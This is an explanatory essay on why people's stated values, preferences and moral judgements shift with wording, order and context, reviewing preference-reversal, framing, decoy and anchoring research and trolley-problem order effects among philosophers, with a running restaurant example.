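# How people's values and decisions change with experience and context, and why stated principles often fail to govern conduct

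## What are values, preferences and principles, and what would count as stability?

People often answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, come to care about different things as they grow older, and act against principles they sincerely hold. Psychologists, economists and philosophers all study these facts. Psychologists measure values, attitudes and character traits, and track them over years. Economists work mainly with preferences, which they usually infer from what people choose. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how a person can judge one action better and then take another. The disciplines use many of the same words but sometimes mean different things by them, so a reader can easily mistake a finding about attitudes for one about values.

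### Six terms and one dinner

Consider Ruth, who believes that animals should not suffer and who is about to order dinner in a restaurant.

A value is a broad, lasting standard of what matters to a person, such as security or fairness, that bears on many choices. Ruth's concern for animals is a value, and it affects what she eats, which shoes she buys, how she votes and whether she would keep a large dog in a small flat. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used classification of ten basic values. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs that are inseparable from feeling, point to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People rank their values by importance, and almost any action involves several of them. When Ruth chooses her dinner, animal welfare competes with pleasure, and perhaps with her wish not to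 be a difficult guest. According to Schwartz, the trade-off among these values guides what she does, and she will rarely notice it unless two of them conflict.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific. Ruth disapproves of battery cages and thinks well of a particular farm outside town. Schwartz distinguishes values, which hold across situations, from attitudes, which usually concern a single action, object or situation. If Ruth reads a bad inspection report, her attitude to the farm may reverse in an afternoon without any change in her values.

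A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether a person states it or shows it in choice. Ruth, for example, prefers the mushroom risotto to the lamb. A principle is a general statement of how one ought to act, which a person accepts and can put into words. Ruth's is that nobody should pay for meat from a farm that treats its animals cruelly. The principle is narrower than the value behind it, and a person could hold the value without ever forming a principle. An intention is a decision to do a particular thing, such as Ruth's decision on the bus to order the risotto. Conduct is what she actually does, which is order the lamb when the waiter arrives.

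Preference has caused the most argument of the six. Hausman (2012), a philosopher of economics, points out in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that everyday questions about preference can be about what someone would choose, what she likes more, or what she considers better. Ruth could sincerely answer "lamb" when asked which she likes more and "risotto" when asked which is better. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's overall comparison, after weighing everything she thinks relevant. On that account, Ruth's taste for lamb is only one of several considerations. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects the proposal and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of this kind. Hausman (2024) defends the proposal against this and other criticisms in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*.

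### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is the ranking a person reports, while a revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from her choices. In the simplest case, if Ruth picks the lamb from a menu that also contains the risotto, the observer infers that she ranks the lamb at least as high as the risotto.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces economists' reliance on choices to a dispute about measurement. Earlier economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure and therefore prefer whatever gives them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but many remained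 suspicious of anything they could not observe in behaviour.

There is also a practical reason for the suspicion. Ruth loses nothing by telling an interviewer that she cares about animals, and she may win some approval. Choosing something at least requires her to give up the other options. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, report that economists distrust stated preferences most where people see some benefit in a self-serving answer.

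Psychologists who rely on self-reports answer that the same act can express very different states of mind. Arslan and colleagues point out that an act that looks daring may be a risk someone took willingly, an impulse she regretted at once, a last resort, or something easy for a person with the right skills. The restaurant's till records one portion of lamb, but not whether Ruth wanted lamb all along, gave in to the smell from the kitchen, has an allergy to mushrooms, or believed that this lamb had lived well on a hillside. Only Ruth has direct, if imperfect, access to most of that.

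Revealed preference faces a deeper difficulty because choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. An observer who does not know what a person thinks each option will lead to cannot infer what she wants from what she chooses. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. Ruth, for example, would prefer a world without factory farms.

Neither psychology nor economics relies on a single method. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, describe a long-standing division within psychology between experimenters, who record choices in controlled tasks, and researchers who study differences between people, often through questionnaires. Economists also use both methods. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived decades of criticism, but acknowledges that some philosophers have recently defended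 it. One defence is that economists often have good reason to ignore the causes of a choice. This seems right for some purposes, such as a restaurant's decision about how much lamb to buy, but someone who wants to know whether Ruth's values have changed needs to know the reasons for her choices.

### The consistency conditions

Under rational-choice theory, the formal account of how a fully consistent person would choose, Ruth may like any dish as long as her preferences are consistent with one another. Four of the theory's conditions matter most here.

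Transitivity requires that if Ruth prefers risotto to lamb, and lamb to fish, she also prefers risotto to fish. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose Ruth keeps those two preferences but prefers fish to risotto, and will pay ten cents to swap any dish for one she prefers. She starts with the risotto and pays to swap it for the fish, then the fish for the lamb, then the lamb for the risotto. She now has the dish she began with and thirty cents less, and the same trades can be repeated. Critics dispute the argument's assumption that she will keep paying at every step regardless of what she has already spent.

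Transitivity also has apparent counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of transitivity can reply that the example shows the limits of human taste, and that transitivity remains the standard for an ideally rational agent.

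The next condition is that Ruth's ranking should not depend on how the options are described. She should rank the lamb the same whether she reads on the menu that four in five of the farm's lambs graze outdoors or that one in five does not. A framing effect, which is a change of answer caused by describing the same options in different words, violates this condition.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking about a person's preferences yield the same ranking. If Ruth chooses the risotto over the lamb, she should not put a higher price on the lamb when asked what each dish is worth to her.

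Finally, her ranking of two dishes should not depend on which other dishes are available. If she chooses risotto over lamb when the kitchen offers only those two, adding fish to the menu should not make her choose lamb. Such a change is a context effect, meaning any change of choice between two options caused by the other options or the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of Erna, a polite dinner guest, challenges this condition. She declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. The orange changes her choice between the apple and nothing, even though she does not want the orange. It is hard to call her irrational, since taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

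The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman counted transitivity and invariance among the substantive assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. They classed comparability, the assumption that a person can rank any two options, as merely technical. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that a good deal depends on this technical assumption. In an example adapted from theirs, Ruth counts one point of animal welfare as worth somewhere between two and three points of taste, but has not settled on an exact weight. A dish that scores 5 on welfare and 5 on taste then beats one that scores 4 and 6, because one extra point of taste cannot make up for the lost point of welfare. If the second dish scores 4 and 7.5 instead, her values do not rank the two, because the 2.5 extra points of taste fall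 within the range she has left open. If she then picks one dish under one description and the other under a different description, neither choice is worse by her own standards.

McKenzie and colleagues also object that two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information. A waiter who volunteers that one lamb in five never goes outdoors is probably warning Ruth, and it would be reasonable for her to act on the warning.

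Violating a consistency condition therefore does not prove that someone has made a mistake. It may not even show that a preference has changed, since some psychologists hold that people often form a preference while answering the question, which they call preference construction.

### Four explanations for a changed order

Suppose Ruth ordered the risotto at a restaurant in March and the lamb there in October. At least four things could have happened, and we cannot tell which from the two bills.

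One is random error. Ruth may have misread the menu, or the waiter may have misheard her. On a questionnaire, she might tick the wrong box or lose attention for a moment. These errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out over many answers from the same person.

Another possible explanation is that Ruth was responding to context. In October she may have been dining with her grandmother, who had recommended the lamb, or the menu may have described the farm more warmly. If so, she should choose the risotto again when the March conditions return.

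Ruth may also have changed in a lasting way, in which case the new choice will persist across companions, menus and moods. Even then, if she has learned that the farm treats its lambs well, her belief and her preference have changed but her value has not. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, fashions, addiction and the effects of advertising are compatible with stable underlying preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such explanations can cover every case, citing the ordinary experience of growing out of childhood pleasures.

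Ruth may instead have failed to act on a value that had not changed. She still thought the risotto was the better choice, but she ordered the lamb and regretted it. Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone acts against their own judgement or resolution about what to do. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish such failures of self-control from failures of judgement, in which a person misjudges what would serve her goals. Ruth would have made an error of judgement if she had trusted a meaningless label on the menu.

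Context and weakness of will are the hardest to separate, because temptation is part of the context. If the smell of grilled lamb leads Ruth to rank the lamb first when she orders, she has responded to context. If she orders it while still ranking the risotto first, she has shown weakness of will. Defining preference as choice removes this distinction, because ordering the lamb would then count as ranking it first.

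### Stability in a group

Researchers who study change over years usually follow groups, and they mean several things by "stable". Suppose five people rate the importance of animal welfare from 0 to 100, and again ten years later.

| Person | First score | Second score | Position, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 75 | 85 | 1st |
| Daniel | 60 | 75 | 2nd |
| Carla | 50 | 60 | 3rd |
| Ben | 35 | 50 | 4th |
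| Anita | 20 | 30 | 5th |

Everyone's score has risen, and the average has gone from 48 to 60. This is mean-level change, a rise or fall over time in a group's average on a measure. Rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their positions relative to one another on a measure over time, is perfect because nobody has overtaken anybody. If Ruth and Anita had instead swapped scores and the others had stayed put, the average would still be 48, and a report of the average alone would miss two large changes. Noba's *Personality Stability and Change* illustrates the distinction with running. The average 35-year-old is faster over five kilometres than the average 55-year-old, but people who are fast for their age at 35 may well be fast for their age at 55.

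Researchers usually express rank-order stability as a correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. To interpret it, they need the measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. If a quarter of the differences come from error, reliability is 0.75, and two sittings of the questionnaire will correlate at only about 0.75 even if nobody has changed. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so if reliability is 0.75 both times, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.80. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), which compared Americans' personality traits in adolescence and fifty years later, puts average rank-order stability at 0.23 before correction and 0.31 after it.

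Correcting for measurement error does not remove the effects of context. If a documentary about slaughterhouses airs in the week of the second survey, all five scores may rise together and fall back within a month. A questionnaire about values, however reliable, also cannot show whether people act on those values, so researchers have to compare what people report with what they do.

### Acting on another person's values

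Suppose Ruth is running late and asks a friend to order for her. The friend knows that she speaks up for animals, and that last time she had the lamb. If the lamb was a slip, he should order the risotto. If she has changed her mind for good, he should order the lamb. If she gave in to temptation, he should probably follow her judgement and order the risotto, though she might resent it. If her choice depended on the company or the menu, he has to decide which setting best reflects what she cares about, and he can't work that out from her past orders.

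Guardians, trustees and doctors who treat unconscious patients face the same problem with more at stake. They can hold someone to values she has given up by mistaking a real change for a lapse, or help her abandon values she still holds by making the opposite mistake. In some cases there may be no right answer. If Ruth's values don't rank two dishes, for example, her friend can order either without going against them.

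## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Ruth's friend assumed that she already preferred either the lamb or the risotto, and that he only had to work out which. Psychologists who believe in preference construction would say that she may have had no preference until the waiter asked.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of evidence for this view. It begins with an analogy that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler drew from a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Like the first umpire, people might have preferences that exist before anyone asks, as body temperature exists before anyone takes it, and may report them with some bias. Like the second, they might simply know their preferences, as they know the multiplication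 table. Or, like the third, they might form their preferences as they answer.

These views predict different results when researchers ask for the same preference in two ways. If people know their preferences directly, the answers should agree. If people have preferences but may perceive them with bias, the answers may differ, but correcting for the bias should bring them together. If people construct preferences as they answer, the two methods can produce different rankings, and neither has to be the true one. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted construction best. Slovic agrees, but applies the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those among jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

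### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The evidence Slovic relies on most is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce it. One pair was:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
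- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is the average amount it would pay over many plays:

- Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so a cautious person could reasonably prefer the safer bet and a more adventurous person the long shot. Procedure invariance requires only that each person put the higher price on the bet they would choose.

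In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, picking the safer bet about half the time. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Their prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the safer bets and $3.56 above it for the long shots. At those averages, they would ask $3.88 for the safer bet in the pair above and $7.50 for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, later putting a higher price on the long shot.

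Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but the table shows that one direction was much more common. Its figures are calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic published for their three experiments.

| Experiment | Price requested | Stakes | Of those choosing the safer bet, share pricing the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share pricing the safer bet higher |
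|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

The students were not indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment, 65% of them never described a preference as "slight", and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. The pricing method did matter, since people generally ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. When the students named buying prices, the gap between the two directions of reversal narrowed.

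The third experiment had only 14 subjects, but they played for money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for final ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the work with patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

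### Attempts to remove the effect

These results worried economists, whose theory assumes that a person's choices reveal a single ranking of the options. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons the reversals might be irrelevant to economics, including that subjects might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. They offered monetary incentives, let subjects declare themselves indifferent, controlled for task order and subjects' income, tested whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

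Other economists raised the stakes further or put the money on the desk in front of the subject. Slovic reports that one of these studies found a somewhat lower rate, but none removed the effect.

Markets were more effective at reducing preference reversals. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared market and non-market settings while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic says this line of work eliminated the reversals under repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that the reversals became less frequent.

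People can learn to rank bets consistently when they trade repeatedly and lose money by being inconsistent. They may form this ranking while trading, so their later consistency does not show that they had one beforehand. Few people choose a career or a surgical treatment often enough to get the same training.

### Why the two rankings differ

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing reveal different preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a test to distinguish these explanations in 1990. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.88 and the long shot at $7.50. The experimenter then asks her to choose between $5 and each bet. If she prefers the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a circle, because she has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot. If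 she takes $5 over the long shot, which she priced at $7.50, she has overpriced it relative to her own choices.

Only 10% of the observed reversals were circular. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied, so the result does not show that choice is the accurate measure.

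Slovic attributes the discrepancy to how much weight people give each feature of a bet. Prices and winnings are both in dollars, so someone naming a price attends more to the winnings. She may start from the $16 prize and adjust down too little for the chance of losing. When she chooses, she has no such starting point, and the odds count for more. As this account predicts, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced the money prizes with things like dinners and cinema passes. People who reversed also spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

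The explanation also applies to cases without risk. Offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of subjects chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

Choosing has its own bias, which Slovic calls the prominence effect. People tend to favour the option that is better on the most important feature, partly because this is easy to justify. Researchers described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Governments that use surveys to set safety spending therefore have to decide whether to follow the ranking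 from people's choices or the one implied by the numbers they fill in, and economists disagree about that.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute the claim that the weights change. In their data, people kept the same view of how likely and how valuable each outcome was whether they were rating a bet's attractiveness or pricing it, but they combined the two differently. Under some conditions, they added them for ratings and multiplied them for prices. On both accounts, the question affects how people work out an answer.

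### Wording, decoys and random numbers

Preference reversals come from changing the type of answer people have to give. Other experiments keep the type of answer the same and change the wording, the set of options or an irrelevant number. Some of these results have replicated much better than others.

The best-known wording experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

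Both versions offer the same programmes, each of which saves 200 people on average. In the first group 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people must have been ready to choose differently under the other wording.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem in 36 samples and again found this framing effect clearly, though it was only about half as large as in the original study.

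In the decoy effect, also known as the attraction effect, adding an option that nobody has a reason to choose changes how people choose between the others. Suppose one restaurant has better service and another is cheaper. Adding a third that costs more than the first and has slightly worse service can draw customers to the first. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested this with products such as cars, beers and restaurants, and found that a decoy raised the share of people choosing the favoured option by about nine percentage points on average.

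In later studies, the attraction effect depended heavily on how researchers presented the options. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found the effect when numbers described every feature, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) obtained it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and do not already have a strong preference between the other two options. Researchers have also reported the effect outside the laboratory, in the market for diamonds.

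The answer also seems to depend on what else people can compare the options with. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies in which framing, decoys and timing had less influence on the prices people named than on their choices. In one study, only 43% of people chose three macarons in a week over two now, but 88% chose three when both dates were almost a year away. Among people who instead said what they would pay for each option, the share who would pay more for three rose only from 76% to 88%. The proposed reason is that naming a price reminds people of what similar things cost elsewhere. On this account, naming a price no longer reduces the influence of context when the options differ in ways that have little to do with market prices, as with blueberry and cherry yogurt.

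*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) concluded that people know how products compare but have little idea what any of them is worth to them. Ariely and colleagues asked business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet students nearly always offered more for the better of two similar products.

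The evidence for this finding has weakened considerably. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found that the same kind of anchor had very weak effects on everyday goods and none on lotteries. *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) found no effect in a large sample when it was obvious that the number was random. An arbitrary number may still affect what people will pay in some circumstances, but the original study is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

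### Preferences people bring with them

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that his field had overstated how much people construct their preferences when asked. People find it hard to judge an option in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and experimenters often pick tasks that give people little else to use. A student choosing between two unfamiliar apartments, each described by two numbers, has no experience to draw on. Simonson holds that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions that exist before anyone tests them and are clearest when people use a product.

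Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree, and point out that the experiments depend on preferences people already have. A decoy can work only on someone who already prefers better service and lower prices. They also give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate, but whose liking for sweet things will lead her to prefer it to broccoli once she has tasted both. On this view, constructing a preference often means translating a general disposition into a ranking of particular products.

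They concede that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent preference produced a particular choice. Simonson's critics also emphasize this difficulty. *Preference construction and preference stability* argues that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear, and that theories of construction have always allowed for stable preferences.

Adding an option to a set can change how people choose among the others. If experience reveals stable preferences, such context effects should fade as people get to know their options. Liu and Trueblood tested this in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* with online workers, who chose between small counting jobs that traded difficulty against length, such as counting 16 objects three times or 24 objects twice. In some rounds the workers had to do the job they picked, so they could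 learn which kind they liked. Added options still affected their choices after this experience, but the option that an added one usually makes more popular became less popular instead. The same reversal appeared with consumer goods and gambles that people had not experienced, so experience cannot be its only cause.

A study of job offers gives Simonson more support. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked students to rate features such as a private office, a short commute and a higher salary. The students then chose between two jobs that each had some of these features, and rated the features again. This time they rated the good features of the job they chose higher than before, and those of the job they rejected lower. A week later, the ratings of desirability had returned to their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students,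 they returned to that level within 15 minutes.

Ratings of importance recovered less completely. Students in the first experiment rated importance on a scale from 0 to 8. Their average rating for the dimensions on which their chosen job did badly fell from 5.7 at first to 4.57 when they decided, and was still only 4.75 a week later. That experiment had just 28 students, so the difference between the two kinds of rating may not mean much. Even so, the return of the desirability ratings is hard to explain unless the students had something fairly stable to return to.

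### The information in a question

In another reply, *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) accept that people construct preferences but deny that this makes them irrational. They argue that some framing effects resemble the waiter's warning about the lambs, because people draw sensible conclusions from the wording. In experiments they cite, people who read a medical treatment's survival rate, rather than its death rate, inferred that it was better than the alternatives. These inferences were enough to produce the framing effect, and blocking them made it smaller.

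The set of options people see can also give them information. In one experiment, people set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an invented language, while the other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. The candidate with better grades received the higher salary when each person saw only one candidate, but the more experienced candidate did when people saw both.

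This apparent reversal of preference may have arisen because people didn't know whether 10 programs was a lot, and those who saw different candidates made different estimates of what was normal. When the experimenters gave these estimates to new subjects, who each judged one candidate, the same pattern of salaries appeared. Similar inferences explained most of the decoy effect in another study cited by McKenzie and colleagues, although the observed effect was somewhat larger than predicted.

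Describing a treatment by its survival rate can suggest that it is better than the alternatives. The disease problem is a harder case because each version describes both programmes in the same terms, so the wording does not obviously recommend either.

David Mandel proposed a different explanation in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). "200 people will be saved" may mean that at least 200 will be, leaving the fate of the other 400 open. If a reader assumes that a quarter of those 400 will also survive, the certain programme saves 300 people, more than the gamble's average of 200. Likewise, "400 people will die" may mean that at least 400 will. If a quarter of the other 200 also die, the certain programme leads to 450 deaths, more than the gamble's average of 400. A reader who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would then choose the certain programme under the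 first wording and the gamble under the second. Mandel found that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect disappeared when he specified exact numbers.

Others have not been able to remove the effect this way. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added the word "exactly" to the disease problem in 2013 and still found it. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, used instructions, examples and quizzes to make sure people knew what the numbers implied. Those who understood that saving 200 meant losing 400 still responded to the frame. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the original result, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

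The information reply explains preference reversals even less well. Lichtenstein and Slovic told their subjects every probability and payoff, so the subjects could learn nothing more about a bet from being asked to price it. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim that people construct preferences rationally in every respect.

### Two meanings of "constructed"

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes a preference that changes with context from one that a person calculates at the time of choice. A preference can have either property without the other. Someone who works out 17 × 24 afresh each time will get 408 whoever asks, so calculating an answer does not have to make it unstable. Someone may also always want soup in winter and salad in summer without calculating anything.

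The review argues that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context affects almost every part of a decision. In the second sense, the degree of construction depends on a person's goals, experience and mental capacity.

The experiments mostly test whether context changes preferences. Preference reversals and the disease problem provide strong evidence that it changes some of them, while decoys and random numbers provide weaker evidence. The idea that people calculate their preferences is more of an inference, though a reasonable one for unfamiliar options, given where people look when they price a bet and how their ratings shift as they settle on a job. Subjects in these experiments reliably wanted more money and fewer deaths, so the results don't show that people come to a choice with no preferences at all. But many subjects had no settled rate for trading a larger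 prize against better odds, or saving some people for certain against a chance of saving more.

Tversky and Simonson suggested in 1993 how stable preferences and context might combine. Kivetz and colleagues give their formula as

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the value a person places on option x when choosing from the set S, v is the part of that value that does not depend on the other options, g is the part that does, and θ is the weight given to context. Suppose that v is 6 for Ruth's risotto, 5 for the lamb and 1 for the fish, that θ is 1, and that the rest of tonight's menu adds 2 to either the lamb or the fish. The extra 2 points would lift the lamb to 7, above the risotto, but would lift the fish only to 3. Context therefore matters most when options are close in value, and the experimenters deliberately made the options in these bets and programmes close.

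Estimating v is difficult because every question that might reveal it is also asked in some context. Researchers can only ask in many different ways and see which rankings stay the same.

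## How much do moral judgements change with wording, order and occasion?

Most of the people who priced bets or compared job offers in these experiments probably did not care deeply about their answers. Moral judgements might be steadier, because people hold many of them with conviction and will argue for them. Psychologists have mostly tested this with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would prevent harm to several others.

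### The switch and the footbridge

Imagine a runaway trolley heading towards five people on a railway track. In the switch case, you can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. One person dies and five live either way, yet most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man. (Whether they would do as they say is a separate matter.)

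Many philosophers explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of achieving it. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Other philosophers reject the doctrine, and some think pushing the man is no worse than pulling the lever.

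The order in which people read the two cases affects their answers, mainly about the switch case, though it shouldn't affect someone with a settled view of both. Demaree-Cotton's survey of the evidence, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), includes a typical result. Among people who read the switch case first, 94% accepted pulling the lever, compared with 78% of those who read the footbridge case first. The figures for pushing the man were 46% and 48%. People who start with the footbridge seem to condemn the push, notice that the lever is similar, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. Those who start with the lever approve of it, but few then feel bound to approve of the push.

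### Testing the experts

Philosophers could reply that the subjects in these experiments were laypeople, and that years of training should protect professionals from these effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence and points out that it was easy to test.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected the judgements of all three groups by about the same amount. At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" amounts to endorsing the doctrine of double effect.

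Every philosopher had read every case before being asked about the doctrine, but the order of the cases still made a difference. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of those who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. The gap widened when the experimenters also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one happens to cause harm. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no less affected by order.

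Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophical skill consists mostly of finding principles to justify judgements that the order of presentation has already influenced. If he is right, the finding is serious, because many philosophers hope to use principles to correct unstable judgements about cases.

However, the result did not replicate. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order had no detectable effect on whether the philosophers endorsed the doctrine.

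| Philosophers who endorsed double effect | After an order that favours treating the cases differently | After an order that favours treating them alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, one pair varied | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, two pairs varied | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, two pairs varied, ethicists with doctorates | 62% | 29% |
| Follow-up, one pair varied | 59% | 62% |

The follow-up dropped the moral luck cases and added others, and only 66 philosophers who did not already know of this research were in the condition closest to the original. One result fits Schwitzgebel's interpretation. Some participants read a version of the footbridge case in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so nobody has to touch him. Philosophers who read this version were more likely than those who read about the push to say later that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally (32%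 against 22%). The cases people have just read may therefore influence some of the principles they endorse, but the evidence that the order of the cases does so is weak.

Order consistently affected judgements of the cases themselves. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated pulling the lever 3.2 on average when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The experimenters told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem and those who said their opinion had been stable before the experiment.

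Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics against such studies. Kauppinen argues that expertise with thought experiments involves considering a case in its theoretical context and alongside related cases, so philosophers have no special advantage when they judge one in isolation. This seems a fair objection to drawing conclusions about finished philosophical work. Participants in the reflection group typically spent about a minute and a half on the first case, while a philosopher may spend years on a book about it. But Kauppinen thereby concedes that a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case deserves no more trust than anyone else's.

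### The size of framing effects

Wording, like order, can affect how people judge a case. In the trolley problem, more people agree with pulling the lever when the question is worded as saving five people than when it is worded as killing one.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Researchers described the same options either positively, as in lives saved, or negatively, as in lives lost. In experiments where each group saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If opinion on a question is evenly divided, an effect of that size means that roughly 60% of people favour an option under one wording and 40% under the other.

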